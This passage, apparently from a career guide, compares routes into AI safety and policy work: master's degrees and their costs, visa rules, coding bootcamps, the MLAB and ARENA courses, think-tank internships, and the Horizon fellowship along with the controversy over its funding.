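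Cambridge normally expects MPhil students who want to continue to a PhD to get an overall mark of 70 per cent. Students who start in October and apply elsewhere by a December deadline have had about two months of teaching and have not begun the research project. Their dissertation and supervisor's reference can help only with an application a year later.

A research assistant starts doing research in the first week, and after a year may have the paper and the reference that a PhD application needs. For an applicant who can already program and knows the basic mathematics, a research assistant job seems clearly better than a taught master's, and it pays a salary instead of charging a fee. But these jobs can be hard to get, and a professor has little reason to hire someone who can't yet do the work. A physicist with no machine learning experience may need the master's to be hired as an assistant.

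Applicants can also do both a master's and a research post. A graduate of an 11-month course could work as a research assistant for the year before the PhD starts, and would then apply with a finished dissertation. Some master's students find part-time research posts at their own university. There is no comparison of how often master's graduates and research assistants with similar records get into good PhD programmes. The argument for research posts rests on what admissions committees say they value, and on how few months a taught course leaves for research.

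### Policy and security degrees

The guide from 80,000 Hours makes the fullest case for a master's in policy, drawing on its authors' experience in Washington and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. According to the guide, think tanks and the US executive branch care more about graduate degrees than Congress does, and people without one may find it hard to reach senior positions. Because policy staff often move between these employers, someone who starts in Congress without a graduate degree may need one later.

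According to the guide, students also benefit from what they learn, though much of this is knowledge of how Washington works. They learn to write short policy memos, which differ a lot from academic essays, and learn how Congress allocates money and which agency is responsible for what. A student interested in AI might study whether export controls on computer chips work, and one interested in pandemics might study how to strengthen the treaty against biological weapons. Classmates and teachers often already have policy jobs, which matters because employers fill many jobs through people they know, without advertising.

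Georgetown University's Master of Arts in Security Studies, in Washington, is one of the courses the guide recommends most often. It takes a year and a half to two years full-time, or two to three years part-time, and most classes are in the evening so that students can work. A third of the 36 credits are in the student's chosen concentration, and three credits must be in technology and security. The degree requires a comprehensive exam, which Georgetown holds twice a year, but no thesis credits. A student who wants a supervised research project would have to arrange one, perhaps through the programme's paid research-assistant posts, which allow up to 20 hours a week.

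Georgetown University's *Admissions and Tuition* lists tuition at $2,758 per credit, or $99,288 for the whole degree at current rates. About 30 per cent of new students have received merit scholarships, most of them worth between 12.5 and 40 per cent of tuition. Even with a 40 per cent award, a student would pay almost $60,000, plus living costs.

Georgetown University's *Career Paths* lists CSET, the think tank that Matheny founded, among the top employers of its graduates, along with the RAND Corporation, OpenAI and the Departments of Defense and State. It doesn't give the number of graduates at each. For the class of 2022, Georgetown's *Alumni Careers* puts 38 per cent in the public sector, 44 per cent in the private sector and 17 per cent in nonprofits, but the university knew the outcomes of only 76 per cent of the class. Its 98 per cent "employment success" rate counts people who were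 not looking for work.

These figures are weak evidence of how much the degree helped graduates. Many Georgetown students already have years of experience in the military, intelligence agencies or defence companies, and some presumably return to the same employers. The outcome figures from Georgetown, Columbia and Texas A&M include no comparison with similar people who didn't take the degree, and none of these universities counts how many graduates work on existential risk.

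The federal government has also become a less reliable destination. The Bush School's *Class of 2025 Employers* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of Texas A&M University's international affairs graduates took federal jobs, down from 44 per cent the year before and 52 per cent in 2023. Only 62 of 89 job-seekers answered the survey, and 53 of them had found a job or further study, so a fall of 16 points amounts to eight or nine people. A fall is still what one would expect. In 2025 President Trump abolished the Presidential Management Fellowship, which 80,000 Hours gives as an example of the prestigious openings a degree can lead to.

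### Biosecurity, nuclear risk and law

One member of the same Texas A&M class went to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, and another was a fellow working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons. A general degree in international affairs can lead to work on nuclear risk, although two people from one class are too few to show how often it does.

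For people who want to prevent pandemics, 80,000 Hours prefers specialised biosecurity policy courses in Washington to a master's in public health, because many public health students are training for state and local health work. It still recommends a general policy degree to anyone who isn't very confident in their choice of field. Students on a general course can specialise through internships and essays, while a biodefence degree is harder to use in other fields.

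A law degree takes three years full-time in the United States. The guide recommends it to people who want to work as government lawyers or change policy through legal advocacy, and who can get into a top law school. The degree also gives them a well-paid alternative if policy doesn't suit them. Someone who only wants to work on AI policy can get most of the same access from a shorter degree.

### What a year costs

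Tuition at the top American policy schools ranges from about $31,000 to $66,000 a year, according to 80,000 Hours, though Princeton pays it for every student it admits. The University of Cambridge's *Course Fees and funding* lists a fee of £45,144 for a full-time course at its public policy school, about two and a half times the fee for the machine-learning degree.

A full-time student can lose as much in salary as they pay in fees. Northwestern University's *MS Technology People and Policy* costs $62,100 and takes one year full-time or two years part-time. The University of Mary Washington's *Class of 2025* (2026) gives a median salary of $50,000, which is a rough guide to the lost earnings, though it covers only recent graduates of one university in Virginia. On that estimate, the full-time degree costs about $112,100 in fees and lost salary.

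Columbia SIPA's *Employment Statistics* reports that the policy school's class of 2025 earned median salaries of $69,000 in the public sector, $80,000 in nonprofits and $88,000 in the private sector. The table uses the public-sector figure and assumes that the degree costs the same part-time. It leaves out tax, living costs, interest and pay rises.

| Choice | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
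| Full-time master's, then a $69,000 job | −$62,100 | +$69,000 | +$6,900 |
| $50,000 job with a part-time master's | +$18,950 | +$18,950 | +$37,900 |
| $50,000 job with free study and no degree | +$50,000 | +$50,000 | +$100,000 |

After two years, the part-time student has the same degree as the full-time student and is $31,000 better off. The full-time student has had an extra year in the new career, which may be worth the money to someone who couldn't have found relevant work without the degree. To catch up financially with the person who studied for free, the full-time student would need to earn an extra $19,000 a year for almost six years. At the nonprofit median, it would take a little under four years.

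Even that is probably optimistic. 80,000 Hours says the average policy master's student is about 26 and has worked for about three years, so some of the salary difference would have come with experience anyway. The calculation also treats the degree only as a financial investment, but someone who wants to reduce existential risk may accept a loss to reach a more useful job. The cost still matters, because debt can make it harder to accept a badly paid post or a short grant later.

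Free study is a strong alternative to a master's degree for technical subjects. Textbooks, recorded lectures and exercises cover much of what a machine-learning master's teaches, and a working program is easy to show an employer. But free study has the same drawbacks as independent research. Policy is harder to learn this way. 80,000 Hours argues that outsiders often don't know which facts matter, and that informal alliances and personalities are hard to learn about from documents. An internship could teach the same things, but many Washington institutions prefer graduate students as interns.

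The guide therefore advises most people to work for one to three years before starting, partly to check that they want a policy career. It warns that students often go straight from college to graduate school because that is the easiest next step. Someone who can get a relevant job without a master's has little reason to hurry, and may later find an employer willing to pay for the degree.

### The right to stay and work

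For a foreign student, the most valuable part of a master's may be permission to work in the country afterwards. In the United States, this usually comes through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets graduates work for up to a year in their field. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can extend it by 24 months.

OPT may soon become much more expensive. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. The university would have to pay but could pass the cost on to the student or employer, according to the National Law Review's *DHS Proposes New OPT Fees* (2026). In November, Alonso's *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* (2026) reported that dozens of institutions had objected that they couldn't afford it.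 The current rules stay in place unless the government issues a final rule. If that rule keeps the proposed fee and the university passes all of it on to the student, the Northwestern degree and a first period of OPT would together cost a foreign student $132,100 before living expenses.

Other restrictions are already in force. Since 15 September 2026, the government has admitted foreign students for a fixed period of up to four years, according to the National Law Review's *More I-94 Monitoring + Timely EOS Filing for Employers* (2026). A master's fits within that period, but most foreign PhD students will have to apply for an extension. The rule also limits the use of a student visa for a second degree at the same or a lower level, according to the National Law Review's *Day One CPT Under the New F-1 Rule* (2026). This could stop a foreign engineer who finishes an American master's from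 staying on as a student to take another in policy. OPT remains available, but Mondaq's *New F-1 Rule* (2026) notes that many graduates who apply after 18 March 2027 may need to file a second application to extend their stay.

The usual next step for foreign graduates is an H-1B visa, which is for jobs that normally require at least a bachelor's degree in a specific field. A master's isn't necessary, but US law reserves 20,000 of these visas a year for people with American master's degrees or doctorates, on top of the 65,000 in the general quota. Georgetown University warns that people who aren't US citizens, which includes H-1B holders, can't become federal employees or take jobs that need a security clearance. A foreign student can therefore expect a security degree to lead to think tanks, companies or work abroad, and may do better with a degree in technology or health policy.

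In Britain, foreign graduates can apply for a Graduate visa, which lets them work without an employer's sponsorship. Under rules that the government announced in 2025, it lasts two years for master's graduates who apply by the end of 2026 and 18 months for those who apply later. Anyone who started a one-year master's in autumn 2026 will finish too late for the two-year visa. PhD graduates get three years. To stay longer, most people need a Skilled Worker visa, and since July 2025 new applicants have generally needed a graduate-level job to get one. This rule applies to the job, not the applicant's degree, so a master's helps only if it makes an employer willing to hire and sponsor them.

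## Bootcamps and short technical courses

A coding bootcamp is an intensive course that prepares people for a first job as a programmer. Most last 12 to 24 weeks, according to *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment*, a World Bank report by Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues on schools in Colombia, Lebanon and Kenya. Some schools take complete beginners, while others set applicants a programming task first. Students spend most of their time writing programs in the languages local employers want, and finish with a portfolio of projects to show at interviews.

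Some schools charge only graduates who find work. Americas Quarterly reported that Laboratoria, which trains women in Latin America, collects tuition only if a graduate gets a job within six months, and spreads the payments over two years. This protects students who don't find work, but it also gives a school a reason to admit people who would have found work anyway.

Programming suits a short course because students usually find out within minutes whether their code runs, so they can make and correct many mistakes in three months. Research ideas take far longer to test, so a bootcamp can help someone become a research contributor but offers almost no practice in the judgement a research lead needs.

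Bootcamps leave gaps even as training for programmers. In tests by Triplebyte, a company that assessed programmers for employers, bootcamp graduates did as well as or better than other candidates at practical programming and web system design (Fortune, 2016). They did much worse at algorithms and at questions about how computers work, topics that a computer science degree usually covers.

### Placement rates and trials

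Mulas and colleagues cite job placement rates of 60 to 100 per cent, depending on the school. These rates depend heavily on which students the school counts. At Laboratoria, for example, more than 80 per cent of students finish the course, and nearly the same share of graduates get a relevant job within six months. If both figures were 80 per cent, 64 per cent of the students who start the course would finish it and get such a job.

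Schools also choose what counts as a job. *Against the odds*, the bootcamp Codesmith's account of its own results, says that staff looked up some graduates on LinkedIn and did not count unpaid open-source projects as employment. This is stricter than accepting whatever graduates put on their profiles, but Codesmith still did the counting itself. Placement rates also can't show how many graduates would have found work without the course.

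Randomised trials deal with that problem by assigning places to applicants by chance. Mulas and colleagues ran one in Medellín, Colombia, in 2016, and found no clear effect on employment. They estimated a rise of half a percentage point, but the trial was so small that the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 11. The result is also hard to interpret because, after 140 people turned down a place, the organisers filled the gaps from the comparison group, and because many participants went back to their studies when the course ended. The results for high-quality jobs are even harder to use, because the report gives the same estimates for them as for starting a business, which looks like a copying error.

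A larger trial offered places on a part-time bootcamp to just over 400 women in Argentina and Colombia. The course raised the chance of working in technology by 9.2 percentage points but lowered the chance of having any job by 9.8 points, according to *Leveraging Digital Tools for Women's Skills Development and Economic Empowerment* (2026), a review by the nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action. Most of the fall came from women who had disliked their jobs at the start and then stopped working, perhaps to wait for better jobs. The researchers followed up soon after the course, too early to learn whether these women found them.

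Two other trials in the review are consistent with this. A ten-week computing course for Nigerian graduates moved some into technology jobs but changed neither overall employment nor earnings. In Nairobi, a ten-day digital skills course raised earnings by about 40 per cent when it came with a guaranteed job referral, but on its own it had weak or negative effects for the first two years. Short courses seem better at changing what kind of work people do than at getting more of them into work, and an introduction to an employer may matter as much as the teaching. All four trials took place in developing countries before AI could write much code, so they are only a rough guide to what a bootcamp would do for someone in London or San Francisco today.

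### The market in 2025 and 2026

Bootcamps had problems before AI began to affect them. Reuters' *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* (2017) reported that at least eight schools had closed or announced plans to close that year. The current slump has several causes. According to AP's *As coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), software job advertisements on Indeed peaked in early 2022, after a pandemic hiring surge. Large technology companies have since used AI for more of their coding.

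Bootcamp graduates now compete with many people with degrees. AP put unemployment among recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1 per cent, and partly blamed the number of students who had enrolled during the boom. It also cited a Stanford estimate that, in the jobs AI affects most, such as software development, employment of workers in their early twenties is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less affected jobs. Students have noticed, and enrolment in computing at four-year American institutions fell by more than 8 per cent in the year to spring 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As computer science enrollments drop, artificial intelligence classes fill up* (2026).

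Launchpad Philly, which teaches programming to young people in Philadelphia, is rewriting its curriculum. The 12 students in the first group to finish its intensive course had little training in AI and struggled to find full-time work, according to Chalkbeat's *AI forces coding program to revamp how it prepares Philly students* (2026). Chalkbeat also mentions a 2025 research review that found bootcamps generally helped people get jobs, but treats that finding as applying to earlier, better years.

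The South Korean bootcamp company Code States shrank from 274 employees to 38, though a row over unqualified instructors contributed, as Lee Eun-seo reported in *취준생 가고 직장인 왔다*. Over roughly the same period, enrolment in the government's digital training scheme rose from 10,263 in 2021 to 47,699 in 2025, and officials moved its focus from basic programming towards the use of AI. So people still want short technical courses, but fewer want courses that only teach coding.

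A university's name on a bootcamp gives students little protection. *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt* (Butrymowicz, 2026) describes a cybersecurity course that shut abruptly despite the support of respected colleges. Other bootcamps are still running, including the University of San Diego's *Coding Bootcamp*, which lasts 13 to 22 weeks and now teaches students to program with AI tools. Before paying for such a course, applicants should find out who actually runs it and what happens to their money if it closes.

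Someone aiming at AI safety could once sensibly start with a commercial bootcamp, get a software job, and then move into machine learning. Getting the software job is now the hard part. The head of an American computing association told AP that employers want people who can supervise AI tools without blindly accepting their output, an ability more common among experienced staff. Researchers need this ability too, because a faulty experiment can run without an error message and still give a wrong answer. Learning to program is therefore still worthwhile, but a large fee for a general coding bootcamp is hard to justify when free courses teach the same basics.

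### Redwood's bootcamp

In September 2021, Aird wrote that he did not know whether any research bootcamps existed. In January 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, held its Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley with Lightcone Infrastructure, which provides services to the AI safety community. According to the organisers' *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the commercial coding bootcamp App Academy. Shlegeris had been a student there. But MLAB was free, and the organisers paid for travel, housing and food.

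Participants had to be strong programmers and know roughly a year's worth of university mathematics. They worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, writing well-known AI models from scratch, including GPT-2, an early language model. In several exercises they loaded the weights (the numbers learned in training) from an existing model into their own code to check quickly whether they had built their version correctly.

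Shlegeris chose small exercises over replicating whole research papers because people learn faster when they get feedback sooner, according to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*. Some participants were surprised by how little of the course was about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Shlegeris thought alignment research on real models required basically the same skills as understanding the models in general, so participants could learn those skills first and apply them to safety later.

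Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and made an offer to a fourth, who took another job. About two-thirds of the group were students who could not start work immediately, leaving about nine who could. Four offers from one employer is impressive for so small a group. But Redwood had picked the participants from many applicants and watched them work for weeks, so the bootcamp may have done more to identify good engineers than to train them.

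Redwood planned about 40 places for a second run of MLAB in August 2022. It has not scheduled a third, but people can still request the curriculum. Others have adapted the idea. ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0* is a course for beginners that borrows from MLAB but spends more time on strategy and governance. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* describes a two-week course in summer 2025 that included replicating important papers.

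### ARENA

The main successor is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which based its early curriculum partly on MLAB's. It takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that many safety researchers share. Coefficient Giving, the EA grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports it. ARENA is therefore part of effective altruism's own training, and a useful comparison for training outside it.

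Its eighth course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, one subject a week:

- an optional week on the basics of neural networks
- transformers, the design behind modern language models, and mechanistic interpretability
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results
- evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves
- a final project, with careers advice

Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA received 571 applications for this course, up from about 370 for the one before. It accepted about 5 or 6 per cent of applicants; its report gives the number selected as 30 in one place and 35 in another. Twenty-seven started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had a PhD or were working on one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. ARENA says it is not an entry-level programme. A programmer who is new to the field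 may have to learn much of the material elsewhere before getting in.

All of ARENA's figures on learning are self-reported. Participants rated their skills out of ten before and after the course, and their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. People who have just finished five hard weeks are likely to feel more capable, and the report includes no scores from a test repeated at the end. Confidence ratings for specific tasks are somewhat more informative. The average for building a simple transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and a participant who had just built one had good grounds for confidence.

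Participants also estimated that learning the material from the four taught weeks on their own would have taken them 9.6 weeks. They put reinforcement learning at 3.3 weeks and evaluations at only 1.3, so the course apparently saved them little time on the latter. One participant thought the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than doing it faster.

The job figures need the most care. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs waiting for them, but all six had their offers before the course began. Six more were applying for particular jobs, and ARENA credits two of those applications directly to the participants' time in London. ARENA says that earlier participants have gone on to the safety organisations Apollo Research and METR and to the UK government's AI Security Institute, but does not say how many. Nobody has compared the people ARENA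 accepted with those it narrowly turned down, although there should be enough near misses among the 571 applicants for such a comparison.

ARENA may be more useful as a test of fit, since it takes only five weeks. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of ten, and only one planned to work outside it, in a neighbouring field. These results are encouraging, but ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to stay in AI safety, so it mostly tests people who have already decided to work in the field.

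### Summer schools, free courses and residencies

University summer schools in machine learning usually last a week or two and consist mainly of lectures by researchers, with some practical sessions. They can show a programmer what people in a field are working on and introduce them to possible supervisors. They are too short for a research project, and many are aimed at PhD students. Some move between universities or skip years, so last year's list is a poor guide to what is open now.

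Free online courses include *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning, and an introductory course on machine-learning safety from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. But IPA cites a dropout rate of around 90 per cent for large online courses in rich countries. It also describes a business course in Ethiopia that researchers offered both on a phone and in person, which 22 per cent finished on the phone and 71 per cent finished in the classroom. Ethiopian business owners are very different from programmers learning about transformers, but the gap supports the view of the ARENA participant who valued the structure most. A learner can get some of that structure by studying with a partner at fixed times.

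An industry residency is closer to an apprenticeship than a course. A company pays someone to work on a research team for several months or a year, often without requiring a PhD. Google and OpenAI have run them. Residents get a mentor, computing power and a real project, which makes this the option outside effective altruism most like an AI safety fellowship. But places are few, and companies open and close residencies as their hiring plans change. For most people, it makes sense to apply when one opens while pursuing another plan.

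### From programmer to first replicated paper

Replicating a paper means repeating its experiment to check whether the result holds. It is a natural first project because someone else has already chosen the question. Google DeepMind's safety team once said it would probably want to interview an engineer who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Five weeks at ARENA come to about 200 hours, so a bootcamp alone would not usually bring someone to that level.

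Suppose a web developer with three years' experience wants to try interpretability. She might go through these steps:

1. She learns the mathematics and PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. A free course covers this, and she can check her own answers.
2. She builds a small language model and loads the settings of a trained one into it. A free course covers this too. If her model's output doesn't match the original's, she has a bug.
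3. She picks a paper. A mentor should help here, because a beginner can't easily tell which results matter or which experiments will fit her budget. An hour's conversation could save her months. Say they choose the work on "indirect object identification", which ARENA also teaches. It asks how GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "After Ana and Ben arrived, Ben gave the keys to".
4. She repeats the experiment. She first confirms that the model prefers "Ana" to "Ben". Then she replaces the activity in one part of the network with its activity on a different sentence, and sees whether the preference weakens. The course has taught her the method, and AI tools can write much of the code, but she has to check that the code measures what she thinks it does.
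5. Her results differ from the paper's. She may have made a mistake, the paper may have left out a detail, or the effect may be weaker than it looked. A course can teach her to try more sentences and compare against a simple baseline. She needs a mentor to tell her which explanation is most likely and when to stop looking.
6. She decides what to test next. This is the start of her own research, and no short course covers it. She could look for a supervisor at a university, a senior colleague at work or a place on a longer mentored fellowship such as MATS.

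The developer could do the first two steps, and most of the fourth, in the evenings without leaving her job. At ten hours a week, a 300-hour replication would take about seven months, but she would need a mentor for only a few of those hours. After the second step, she will also have something to show a possible mentor. A researcher with little time is more likely to answer someone who has a working model and a specific question than someone who asks how to get started.

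## Think-tank internships and funded placements

A think tank is an organisation that studies public policy and tries to persuade officials to act on its findings. Some, such as CSET, belong to universities, and many others are independent nonprofits. According to Wellesley College's *Introduction to Think Tanks*, their experts usually have years of experience in government or international work and a master's or PhD. They write reports and books, run events and sometimes testify to Congress, but don't usually write the law. Their influence is hard to measure, since talking an official out of a bad idea may do more good than publishing a long report but leaves nothing to count.

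Think tanks get their money mainly from foundations, companies, governments and wealthy individuals. CSET has depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

A think tank's donors can damage its reputation even if they don't influence what it publishes. Geier (2016) reported that the Brookings Institution publicly defended its independence that year after a New York Times article about its corporate donors. *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (Jacobin, 2026) reported that the Searchlight Institute, which favours lighter regulation of AI, had a board member with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia. Applicants should look up a think tank's donors and board before accepting a job, because later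 employers may do the same.

### From intern to official

Most people without a graduate degree start as interns or research assistants. They check facts, summarise bills and hearings, help with events and, if their supervisor trusts them, draft parts of reports.

Interns learn to write for people with very little time. An aide may have ten minutes to prepare a senator for a meeting, so a useful memo starts with the recommendation and gives only the evidence the senator will need. Interns also learn about timing. An excellent paper on an export rule is nearly worthless a week after the government settles the rule, so staff track when committees will vote and agencies will accept comments.

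Some of what fellows learn is hard to pick up from outside. Victoria Houed worked in the office of the Speaker of the House through TechCongress, a nonprofit that pays technologists to spend a year in Congress. She told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that she had arrived knowing only what she saw in the news. She found that a member's committee, seniority and place in the leadership all mattered more than having good ideas.

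A politics graduate might spend a summer at a think tank, checking the footnotes of a report on chip exports and writing two-page summaries of hearings. If her supervisor likes the summaries, she could be hired as a research assistant. Over the next two years she might help write several short papers and brief one Senate aide so often that he starts to ring her with questions. When his committee needs a junior staff member, he could recommend her as clear, careful and on time. To stay and run her own research instead, she would probably need another degree, since higher-level posts require a PhD or experience as an academic, according to MIT's *Think Tanks (Research Institutes & Policy Institutes)*.

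Lars Erik Schonander made a similar move after briefing congressional staff for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He told Roll Call that it "felt odd" to recommend policies without having worked in Congress. He then spent a year with the Senate Small Business Committee through TechCongress, where he helped write proposals to renew a large federal programme that funds research by small companies.

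### Aird's proposal and Locke_USA's reply

Aird proposed that funders place people at prestigious think tanks, with the funder or the researcher choosing a topic they especially cared about. He thought think tanks would allow more freedom than universities because their reports don't have to pass peer review or suit a journal. He had also heard that some think tanks would take money for a particular person to work on a particular subject, even one outside their usual field.

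A forum user called Locke_USA liked the idea but doubted that think tanks were so free, replying that some academic journal or conference will take a paper on almost any topic, whereas a think tank wants work that policymakers will see as relevant. Few would be interested in speculative research about the long-term future.

Locke_USA also thought Aird had treated two kinds of funding as one. Think tanks welcome someone who brings a salary and is flexible about what to work on, because they are glad to have free labour. But many reputable think tanks would turn away someone whose funder had already decided what that person should write, because they are afraid of appearing to have been bought. Locke_USA's solution was to join a think tank that already works on the subject.

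Locke_USA guessed that a large majority of EA researchers, "probably >75%", would have a hard time with these constraints, including many who say they are interested in policy. The guess is informed but not based on a survey. It concerns how well researchers would suit one kind of workplace and is little evidence of their ability.

The guess may also be out of date for people who work on AI. Legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in the first half of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In 2021, most officials would probably have considered a paper on how to test advanced models for dangerous abilities speculative, but many of them now need one. It is still hard to interest them in a paper on how to value people who will live ten thousand years from now.

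Locke_USA's earlier guide, *Working at a (DC) policy think tank* (2021), describes the kinds of think tank, the work people do in them and how to find a job. It recommends think tanks for building skills and networks and for promoting important policy ideas. This is consistent with the warning to Aird, because someone who wants to influence government needs to learn what officials can use, and working within a think tank's constraints is part of that training. A future research lead would probably be better off in a good PhD.

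### How Horizon puts people in Washington

When Remco Zwetsloot was recruiting for CSET in 2019, he met many people who understood AI but had no policy experience, and he thought hiring them was "really risky". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

Open Philanthropy agreed to try a technology policy fellowship for such people, and in 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Zwetsloot ran the trial and turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon selects and pays the fellows, the fellows decide which offices and think tanks to approach, and the host directs their work. This is close to the flexible funding that Locke_USA thought reputable think tanks would accept. However, the funder can't choose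 the topic, and being able to do so was part of what made Aird's version attractive to funders.

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for fellows who will start in 2027. It offers three levels:

| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary, per year | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 | Think tanks |
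| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 | Think tanks, Congress, executive branch |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | 12 months | $190,000 or more | Think tanks, Congress, executive branch |

Fellows may be able to renew for a second term. On top of their pay, they get $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving costs. Pay has risen since 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said then that he didn't want pay to be so high that it would attract people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

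Applicants answer written questions, have interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. They don't need policy experience, but the strongest can usually show technical knowledge from a job, a course or serious independent study. The deadline was 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. From January to March, new fellows take a part-time remote course on how the federal government works and how to write memos. They talk to possible hosts in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Students can therefore apply and train before they graduate, but the process is slow for someone who needs a job soon.

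Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service claims that nearly all its fellows find a host. It has placed more than 80 since 2022, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. TechCongress is older but takes fewer people each year. It has placed 140 in 11 years, and its *Where They're Serving* announces a 2026 cohort of 15.

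Horizon reports that more than 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. About two-thirds of TechCongress alumni have moved into public service or nonprofits. The two organisations count different jobs and recruit different people, so these figures don't show that Horizon is better at keeping people in policy. Horizon looks for applicants who are willing to stay in public service, so it should expect a high rate even if the fellowship changes nobody's plans.

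Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, interviewed several current and former fellows for its favourable review, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. All of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But they were a small group with good reason to be grateful, and the reviewers thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Horizon could learn more by following up the finalists it turned down.

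For someone who can get one, a funded placement looks like a much better first step than a policy master's. A junior fellow earns $39,000 in six months, while the year-long Northwestern degree costs $62,100 in tuition. The fellow doesn't get the graduate degree that many senior posts require, but will be better able to decide whether it is worth paying for.

A fellow's salary and stipends come to about $150,000 a year, and EA donors have paid a large share of Horizon's costs. The host provides the desk, the work and the daily supervision. Donors are therefore spending money, which EA had plenty of in 2021, to save senior people's scarce time. This benefit differs from the one Aird had in mind when he wrote about saving EA's resources.

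### The dispute over who pays

The fellowship drew little public attention until Politico published its article in October 2023. Horizon fellows were then working for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system for advanced AI. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the article for Fortune a few days later and described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert.

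Some critics objected mainly to the views they thought the money was promoting. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would concentrate on human extinction and neglect the harm AI was already doing through bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that Congress would pass one law on AI and then lose interest, which would give a great advantage to whoever set the agenda first.

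Raji also thought that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply with it. Open Philanthropy had links to two of them. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, and that rules for the most advanced models would cost large companies more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". So it is hard to argue that the fellows were simply serving the AI industry.

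Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected more generally that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Applied strictly, his rule would end many long-standing fellowships, including the one on which TechCongress modelled itself. In that programme, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity with an obvious interest in health policy, sends medical professionals to Congress.

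David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. This demand is smaller and has better evidence behind it. Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, and Politico used that information in its reporting. But Zwetsloot did not answer when the reporter asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant.

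Zwetsloot said that Horizon had no policy goals, didn't send fellows to particular offices and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from anyone who seems to want a specific policy outcome. This rule should stop a donor from buying a position on a bill, but a donor could still pay to make one kind of expert more common in Congress, which is closer to what Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared.

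The selection of fellows therefore matters more than any instructions they receive afterwards. In August 2022, an Open Philanthropy document about the fellowship said that it would consider people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The line about shared interests was gone from Horizon's page by the time of the article. The first group was therefore probably tilted somewhat towards people with that interest, at least in who was encouraged to apply. It is difficult to judge from outside whether the tilt lasted.

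It is also hard to find out what the fellows did. A spokesperson for Young said that his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip-making and research, and later got a permanent job with the committee. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. None of this shows that a fellow changed a law to suit a donor, but offices have little reason to volunteer such information.

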